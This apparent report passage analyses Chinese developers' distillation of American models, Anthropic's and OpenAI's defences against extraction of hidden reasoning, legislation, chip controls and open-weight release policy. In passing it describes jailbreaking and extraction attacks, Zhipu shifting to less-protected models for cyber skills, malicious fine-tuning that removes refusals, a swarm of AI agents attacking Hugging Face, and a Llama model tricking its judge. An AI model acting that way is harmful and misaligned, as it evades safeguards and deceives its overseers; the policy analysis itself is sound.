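All these counts come from Anthropic, but others have made similar accusations. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had also reported campaigns by Chinese companies. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

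The models' own outputs also suggest that some developers may have trained on stronger models. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Researchers have compared the words that different models overuse, and the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Google's. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who describes this work, isn't sure how much weight to give it, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on DeepSeek's data. The web is full of chatbot text, so a model can come to resemble another even if its developer never paid for access to the other.

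Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers, which it doesn't name, deny that distillation explains their progress. Zhipu AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Most of the more detailed replies come from people outside the accused companies, who defend distillation without disputing the counts. According to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, a 1 August article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, dismissed the charge of intellectual property theft and called distillation a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the White House, which took up the accusations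 in an April memo, wants to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers see anything unethical in training on American models, since the American companies built theirs from internet text they got for free.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

In an April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho considers how a company might keep up with a rival that has ten times its computing power. It could invent better methods, replicate the rival's methods, or use the rival's models. For each, Ho asks whether the smaller company would benefit more than the larger one, because an approach that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

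Ho thinks companies with more computing power probably invent faster, although a shortage of chips also encourages invention. DeepSeek's compressed attention design and its training method GRPO both save computing power, and a company with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But researchers need chips to find out which ideas work, and AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer, also bring larger gains at larger scale. Richer companies can hire more of the best people. Ho puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

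Replication can be quick. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little more than an outline of its design. After OpenAI introduced o1, several companies had their own reasoning models within months. But Ho notes that even a company that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months for the training run, during which the leader would move on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply look up what works. The leaders can also copy these companies, and more easily when the companies publish their methods and weights.

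The third route favours the follower much more clearly, because the company with the best model has no better one to learn from. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can buy examples of what the leading models learned from this training. Ho guesses that this makes a follower's computing power several times more valuable, but probably not ten times. He notes that MiniMax may have got about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as it took to make the R1 copies.

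Ho concludes that Chinese and open-weight developers probably can't fully make up a tenfold disadvantage, though he doesn't rule it out. Of the three routes, he thinks only invention gives a company a chance of overtaking the leader. Replication and distillation mainly help it catch up, which is enough to meet the fixed target.

### How many months is access worth?

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times, which reports this, puts the current lag at three to six months, so by Khan's estimate it could grow to as much as nearly a year. The newspaper doesn't say how he arrived at the estimate.

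ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarises a similar estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates from evidence such as the R1 copies that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

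To compare this with Ho's guess, suppose that every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 / 4, or 3.25 months, and

lag = 3.25 × log₂(16 / m)

where m is the factor by which access to stronger models multiplies the value of the follower's own computing power.

| m | Remaining gap in effective computing power | Lag in months |
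|---|---|---|
| 1 (no access) | 16 times | 13 |
| 2 | 8 times | 9.75 |
| 4 | 4 times | 6.5 |
| 8 | 2 times | 3.25 |

On this simple model, IFP's 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of four, which fits Ho's "several times". Both estimates rely on the same experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The remaining 6.5 months also match the lag that researchers have measured, but this doesn't confirm the estimate either. Distillation is one of several possible explanations for why Chinese models are only about half as far behind as their computing power would suggest. ChinaTalk mentions another. The leading companies pay a premium for the newest training data and practice environments, which suppliers often sell for much less a few months later, so a company that waits can buy the same material cheaply without sending any requests to Claude. If these later purchases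 explain some of the difference, distillation explains less of it.

A follower with a lag of 6.5 months reaches the frontier's old level well within a year, but one with a lag of 13 months takes a month too long. These figures are for companies with a sixteenth of the leaders' computing power. An American competitor with plenty of chips would have less catching up to do and would depend less on another company's model.

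### Doubts about the estimates

Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to what Chinese developers achieve with post-training, or that its effect can easily be expressed in months. He wrote this in Interconnects the day Anthropic made its February accusations, drawing on his work training the Olmo models. In his experience, copied answers are hard to fit into a training process and can't replace the practice of the model being trained. He says a little copied data can give a company with no training process of its own a massive boost in some skills, but the benefit is small in others. The skills in which Claude stands out also change every few months, so an average across skills wouldn't mean much.

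The September figures weaken one part of Lambert's case. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that he assumed in February, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of examples used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Alibaba evidently thought the data was worth a large effort. But the volume alone doesn't refute his other points, since nobody outside Alibaba knows how much the data improved its models.

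Lambert himself wrote in May, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, that keeping America's lead depended in important part on stopping Chinese companies from hacking or jailbreaking paid interfaces to extract what the developers had tried to hide. His emphasis may have changed more than his view, because he was writing about those efforts specifically and still defended ordinary distillation as a core technique.

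*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that Chinese progress wouldn't suffer greatly if access ended. Copied reasoning mostly gives a model a good start, and the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Without a stronger model to copy, a company can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the correct attempts, which works but wastes some computing power. R1-Zero learned to reason without starting from copied examples. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write solutions, as American companies already do. The developer suspects that Chinese companies copy from models instead because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

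According to the same essay, a shortage of varied practice environments that models can't cheat usually holds reinforcement learning back, along with unreliable checking of answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies used Claude to help with both, Alibaba to develop environments and Zhipu to write tests and judge answers. If Anthropic is right, a company that lost access to Claude would have to replace this help as well as a source of model answers, and estimates based on copied answers alone would leave out the loss of that help.

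The value of access also depends on how well copied skills work outside benchmarks. The White House memo said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original, though they may seem to on selected tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's skill at cybersecurity. Chinese models remained months behind in the later government tests on cyberattacks, which supports the memo more than the reply. If copying inflates benchmark scores, losing access would increase the lag measured by benchmarks more than the real lag.

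### ByteDance does without

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven gives two reported reasons. The Information wrote that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, paraphrased Zhang as saying that a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would find it difficult to get ahead.

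According to Hindustan Times, Zhang admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This is some of the best evidence that access matters, since an executive rarely has a reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own policy. But the effect is hard to quantify. ByteDance had used OpenAI's products for distillation before it banned distilling closed models in 2023, so it isn't clear how much changed in July. The reports also don't include how far behind it fell.

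ByteDance can wait because its other businesses bring in money. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, also from July, argued that large Chinese technology companies need distillation much less than independent AI developers do, because they have their own data. It noted that Anthropic hadn't publicly caught any of them. Two months later, Anthropic named Alibaba as the source of the largest distillation campaign it had measured. Evidently, a stronger model can still be useful to a company that has plenty of data and money but is in a hurry. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers copied Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast".

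### What Anthropic and OpenAI closed off in autumn 2026

Closed developers hide most of their models' reasoning from users, but in August they learned of a flaw that let outsiders recover it. Anthropic and OpenAI then took steps to fix it. Anthropic now restricts which accounts can reuse Claude's hidden reasoning, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks.

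On 12 October, Anthropic announced that the amount of reasoning harvested from Claude had fallen by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI made a similar claim. Its testers, who try to recover hidden reasoning, succeeded 54% of the time before the changes and less than 1% afterwards.

These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic can't count what it fails to detect. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that Anthropic's figures rest on internal evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

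Even a real cut of 99% could leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, 1% of them would contain 15 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek used to make the R1 copies. Much of that text would not be reasoning, and copying today's frontier models may take more examples than copying R1 did. But a competitor that picks its examples carefully may need far less data than it was collecting in the summer.

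ChinaTalk explains that hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, almost everything worth copying is in the reasoning. When a model writes software, its user has to see which files it edits, which tests it runs and what code it produces. A competitor can copy those steps, check the code by running it, and then train further with reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved substantially after training on these reconstructions.

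A judge model's grades are even harder to hide, because they are what the customer is paying for. A developer can refuse to grade answers for customers it suspects, but a competitor that loses its account can switch to an open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-120b. Competitors therefore depend on rented access mainly for reasoning to copy, and much less for grades of their own models' answers to use in training.

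If one developer tightens its defences, competitors can also switch to another's model. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to get cyber skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it thought less well protected. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US government centre assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. By Epoch AI's measure, it was still six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. The safeguards on Fable may have limited what Zhipu got, but they didn't stop it from making progress.

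### Weaker teachers or fewer chips?

In late November, Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow from three to six months to nine months. It attributed the growth to defences against distillation and a shortage of chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Reuters reported that Zhipu AI had delayed its releases because it had fewer advanced chips. The Information reported that hidden reasoning was causing difficulties for DeepSeek, which was also trying to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

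In the simple model above, a longer lag wouldn't reveal which restriction caused it. If Chinese companies lost half their computing power but kept the same access to American models, the computing gap would grow from 16-fold to 32-fold, and the lag from 6.5 months to 9.75. If they kept their chips but access became half as valuable, with m falling from four to two, the lag would also be 9.75 months, so either change could account for the whole forecast.

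Restrictions on chips and on access to a stronger model reinforce each other. A company that can't train its model on a stronger model's outputs has to let it learn by trial and error, which takes more chips, so access to a stronger model matters more when chips are scarce. Anthropic says that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Measuring the two effects separately and adding them up would therefore be misleading.

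A nine-month lag might not be new. In the spring, well before these restrictions, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's widening gap with the fairly constant one on Artificial Analysis's index. If a forecast starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and reaches nine months on a different measure, the apparent widening could come entirely from the change of measure.

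The results published since October don't show a clear change. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December was 93 days. Around the same time, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests, which is within the range of estimates from before the restrictions. The 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index in late November was wide, but the index had just changed its methods and Anthropic had just released a stronger model. Kimi K3 had already fallen from third on that index in July to ninth by mid-September, before Anthropic announced its results, because American companies had released better models.

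The restrictions have also not had time to take full effect. Companies that collected Claude's reasoning from May to July could keep training on it through the autumn. If a training run takes about three months, as Ho supposes, the first models trained mainly on data collected since October would appear in early 2027 at the earliest.

Those models could help show whether the main cause is the loss of hidden reasoning or a shortage of chips. If it is the loss of hidden reasoning, Chinese models should slip most in mathematics and science, and least in programming, where much of the work remains visible. A chip shortage should slow progress in all three, perhaps most on the long programming tasks that need the most training. ByteDance is also a useful comparison because it stopped copying before the defences were introduced. If it gains on its Chinese rivals in 2027, the more likely reason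 is that they lost access to the models they copied, whereas if they all slow down together, the chip shortage is more likely.

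## What can developers and governments do about it, and at what cost?

Most people who want to lengthen competitors' lag want the time it gives them. When a closed model first becomes able to do something dangerous, such as turning software flaws into working attacks, its developer can limit who uses it while software makers fix the flaws. That period ends once an open-weight model can do the same. Mythos Preview made such an advance in April 2026, and three months later Kimi K3 still couldn't produce the most serious kind of attack in government tests. If releasing a weaker model helps competitors catch up sooner, software makers have less time to fix flaws.

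### How much slowing down does a lead allow?

A lead also gives the developers who hold it room to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls on them to do so because AI has been speeding up AI development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he isn't asking them to stop training.

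Amodei also writes that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this passage to dispute it.

A little arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose the leaders are L months ahead and slow to a fraction p of their usual pace, while their rivals carry on as before. The lead then lasts

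T = L / (1 − p)

months. With a six-month lead, the leaders can work at half speed for a year, or at three-quarters speed for two years. Either way, the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been. A lead of L months therefore buys L months of delay, however the leaders spread it out.

Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Most estimates put the lead at three to eight months, so it would not provide even one extra year. The Institute for Progress estimates that ending distillation altogether would extend the lead to about 13 months, just enough for one. Any further delay would need an agreement with China, which is the last of the three steps in Amodei's plan and probably the hardest.

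The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes that rivals keep their pace when the leaders slow down. A company that trains on Claude's answers has less to learn if Claude improves more slowly. This creates a tension in the plan, because cutting Chinese companies off from Claude would lengthen the lead but also make their progress less dependent on Anthropic's, so they would slow down less when Anthropic does.

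Qian objects that no lead will ever seem long enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on chips and distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how far ahead it needed to be. Chinese models have consistently been months behind on benchmarks, yet people still say that China is catching up, and point to its engineers, electricity or data. Qian finds these arguments weak. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and extra electricity doesn't help much without advanced chips.

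Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. A longer lead is still useful, because each extra month allows a month's delay. But anyone who defends a costly restriction as a way to gain time should say how much time they want and what they will do with it. Amodei's figure of a year or two could be the target, provided the companies committed to slowing down once they had that lead.

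### Testing what a model could become

A developer that is unsure how much its model could improve can try improving it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. The hacking training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

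The trained models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier and rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but they did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is evidence that further training doesn't always close the gap. OpenAI had some of the best training methods in the world and knew the model better than anyone, yet it couldn't bring gpt-oss-120b up to o3 in these two fields. The study's comparison with what people could already download was also the right way to assess marginal risk.

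The test's main limit is that it was done in August 2025, while the weights will be available indefinitely. A competitor that starts a year later has stronger judges to grade the model's answers and stronger models to copy, some of which, such as Kimi K3, are free to download. A developer can repeat the test as judges improve, but it can no longer withdraw the model if the result is alarming.

A developer could allow for this by releasing a model only if, after further training, it stays well below the capability level that worries the developer. It is hard to say how large the margin should be. A better judge made little difference in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, but training a Qwen model on R1's answers improved its mathematics much more than reinforcement learning alone did. A developer that tests only reinforcement learning could therefore miss most of the possible improvement,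 so it should also try training its model on answers from the best model it can get.

A frontier developer can run the test at little extra cost because it already has the staff and chips. The test is harder for a small company or a university, and their results would be weak evidence of what a better-equipped competitor could do. OpenAI's study covered only two dangerous fields. A developer worried about losing customers would have to run a similar test on the work those customers pay for.

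### Waiting, holding back the base model and setting terms

Delaying the release of a model's weights reduces the head start it gives competitors. If a developer had released a model at GPT-5's level in August 2025, competitors would have had a better base than any they could then download. The same release would have saved them very little work after Kimi K2.6 reached that level in April 2026.

Competitors and ordinary users both want a model better than the ones they can already get, so a developer that waits until its model no longer helps competitors has also waited until few other people need it. But unlike the other options, waiting doesn't require anyone's cooperation and lets the developer change its mind later.

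A developer can instead publish only the post-trained version and withhold the base model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This might help a little, because reinforcement learning sometimes adds more to a model that hasn't been through post-training. But it doesn't stop a competent team. NVIDIA and the Stanford group behind s1 both started from models already trained to follow instructions, and got close to the frontier in mathematics or science. The restriction also makes research harder. Yue and colleagues could show what reinforcement learning does to a model only because they had the models from before and after it.

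Licences are the weakest of the three, and a developer might choose to loosen them. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped this prohibition with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, allowing companies to train other models on Llama's answers as long as they displayed "Built with Llama" and began the name of any model they distributed with "Llama". Meta evidently expected to gain more from letting others build on its work than from trying to stop them.

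NVIDIA followed the naming rule by putting "Llama" first in Llama-Nemotron, but DeepSeek put it near the end when it named one of its R1 copies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. If a famous company can overlook such a visible condition, a ban on training with a model's outputs would be much harder to enforce, because that training happens in private.

A licence can still affect companies that a court can reach. Meta's Llama licence also requires a company to ask for permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, a condition that applies only to a handful of very large companies. An American company of that size would find it risky to ignore the clause, but it could choose a different model. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and said explicitly that others could use it for distillation.

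### Acting against distillation

All these choices concern the released model, but the competitor also needs a stronger one to distill, and governments have concentrated on that. The main difficulty is that distillation, though it breaks a developer's terms of use, isn't illegal, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes. The newspaper carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found distillation in universities and ordinary industry as well as at AI companies.

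In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 30,000 times as many. A system that looks for unusual traffic might detect collection on Alibaba's scale, but it would have little chance of detecting the university's. Even a small collection can be useful, since the s1 model needed only 1,000 examples.

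The Trump administration has so far relied on warnings. In April 2026, the White House issued its memo on foreign distillation and promised to act against companies that exploit American models, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (Associated Press, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for industrial-scale covert copying. In talks that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. By mid-October, the U.S. government had not blacklisted anyone for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

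The American security agencies' September advisory recommended that developers get better at detecting suspicious accounts, share what they learn with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). Altering answers could do real damage if the developer's suspicion is wrong, because an honest customer would unknowingly get worse answers and might rely on them for medical or engineering work.

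Congress has several bills on the subject. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, or H.R. 8283, has had the most support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, by 43 votes to none according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* sets out what it would require:

- The government would investigate who is extracting capabilities from American closed models, report to Congress within 210 days and update the report every year for three years.
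- The State Department would publish a list of the people and companies responsible, and could keep a name on it for up to five years.
- Within the same 210 days, a committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the American export blacklist.
- The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it.

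The bill before the U.S. Congress describes training on a model's outputs with its owner's permission as a legitimate research method. It was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), a bill from August whose full name is the Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act, opens by calling the extraction of closed models' capabilities by "persons of concern" a threat. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced on 22 October, is much milder. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that it would have the standards agency NIST work with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. A definition would help, because one company may currently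 see theft where another sees ordinary use of a service it has paid for. Chinese developers have reportedly asked their own regulator where the boundary lies.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that technical defences alone can't stop these campaigns, because a company that gets caught faces no real penalty and can open new accounts within hours. It recommends first adding offenders to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. If the copying continued, the president would stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for AI training, and finally impose full blocking sanctions.

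Zhipu AI is a difficult case for this plan. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu has since released several of the best open-weight models and, by Anthropic's account, drawn heavily on Claude. Blacklisting may have made it harder for Zhipu to get chips, but it evidently didn't stop the company from using Claude. Just Security acknowledges that blacklisted companies can rent chips abroad and that some have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, but says the later steps would close these gaps.

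Those steps would also cause more disruption, both to cloud companies and to businesses that have built Chinese models into their work. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. Just Security argues that the risk is worth taking. Whether it is depends on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, which is disputed. One American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors.

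Somewhat better evidence supports the technical defences that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in the autumn. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but didn't, which one person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. That explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month. Still, the delay is concrete, and the defences required no new law.

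None of this affects a competitor that grades its model's answers with an open-weight judge. The bills also target foreign adversaries, so they would not affect an American competitor. An American developer worried about a domestic rival has to rely on its terms of use and licence.

### Limiting chips

A competitor that has both the weights and a stronger model still needs computing power to use them. The Commerce Department's new rule, in force since 19 November, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

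That number can be compared with the training runs behind the models built on other developers' weights. The estimates for Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 below assume each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed.

| Training | Computing power | Time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| s1: fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | About 7 GPU-hours | Under a minute |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra: reinforcement learning | About 140,000 GPU-hours | About 8 days |
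| Kimi K2.5: all training | 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations | More than 7 months |
| Composer 2: what Cursor added | About 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations | Nearly 2 years |

These times are rough and assume that the work would divide perfectly among the chips, but the differences are so large that this hardly matters. A company that stays below the threshold can still copy a stronger model's answers and do a good deal of reinforcement learning, but it would need more than a year to repeat what Cursor did. The rule therefore restricts only the methods that need a lot of compute, including pre-training a new base model, which is how the leading Chinese developers have kept up.

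Early reports suggest that this could slow them considerably. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with its plans told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the frontier reaches a new level at a random point between two releases, the average wait for the next release is half the interval. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add about three months to the average wait, even if each new model were as good as Moonshot had hoped. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could also slip into 2027 or later because of the new rule. Both companies have a reason to exaggerate the effects of a rule they oppose, but they also have a reason to play down those effects, because they have investors and customers to reassure.

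Congress may restrict chip exports further. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Senate proposal to ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China through the annual defence bill. The version the House passed contains nothing comparable. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.

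Opponents say such controls hurt American companies and help their Chinese rivals. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a politician who voted in 1998 to treat communications satellites as munitions now regrets the result. Foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American export rules. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier.

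Huawei's growth is a drawback of the controls, but it doesn't show that they have failed. Demand for AI chips has risen almost everywhere, so Huawei's sales would probably have grown even without the controls. If its chips were already a good substitute, Moonshot would have less reason to worry about losing access to Nvidia's. The satellite example is more persuasive about the long run. A control that works for three years while the other side builds its own industry may be worthwhile for someone who needs three years, but a mistake for someone who wants to stay ahead for twenty.

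Export controls also burden other countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with exceptions for some American companies. Businesses there with no connection to China will have to wait for permission or explain who their customers are.

### What open releases are good for

All of these measures have drawbacks. Those that reduce open releases hurt the people who benefit from free models, which is easy to overlook because these people are scattered and mostly don't lobby. The clearest benefit is to customers. Rival hosts can undercut a model's own developer, as one did with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Customers can also switch suppliers, or run the model themselves, if a supplier raises its price or cuts them off.

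Much of what outsiders know about training also comes from open weights. For example, Liu and colleagues caught their Llama model tricking its judge because they had trained it themselves, which they couldn't have done with a model they could only rent. Developers of closed models do such research internally, but they choose what to publish and nobody else can repeat it. Withholding weights from competitors would also keep independent researchers from finding a model's flaws this way.

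Organisations that can't use Chinese models depend on whatever American and European developers publish. Zhou reports that the US government is responding to Chinese open-weight models partly by trying to strengthen American ones. Discouraging an American release would therefore be self-defeating unless the model was well ahead of the free alternatives.

The best argument for releasing a weaker model is that similar models are already public. Since January 2026, several companies have published models of nearly the same quality within weeks of each other. If we count only what one more release adds, a developer gives up little by publishing its own model, and its users gain one they can keep.

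Each developer can truthfully claim that its own release changes little, but the releases together save competitors a great deal of work. Cursor could have managed without Kimi K2.5, but if every Chinese developer had withheld its weights, the best base left might have been gpt-oss-120b, which scores 7.4 points lower than K2.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is nearly as large as the frontier's gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The United States couldn't change the combined effect by restraining its own developers, because most of the best free models come from China, where the government is encouraging factories to adopt smaller and cheaper ones.
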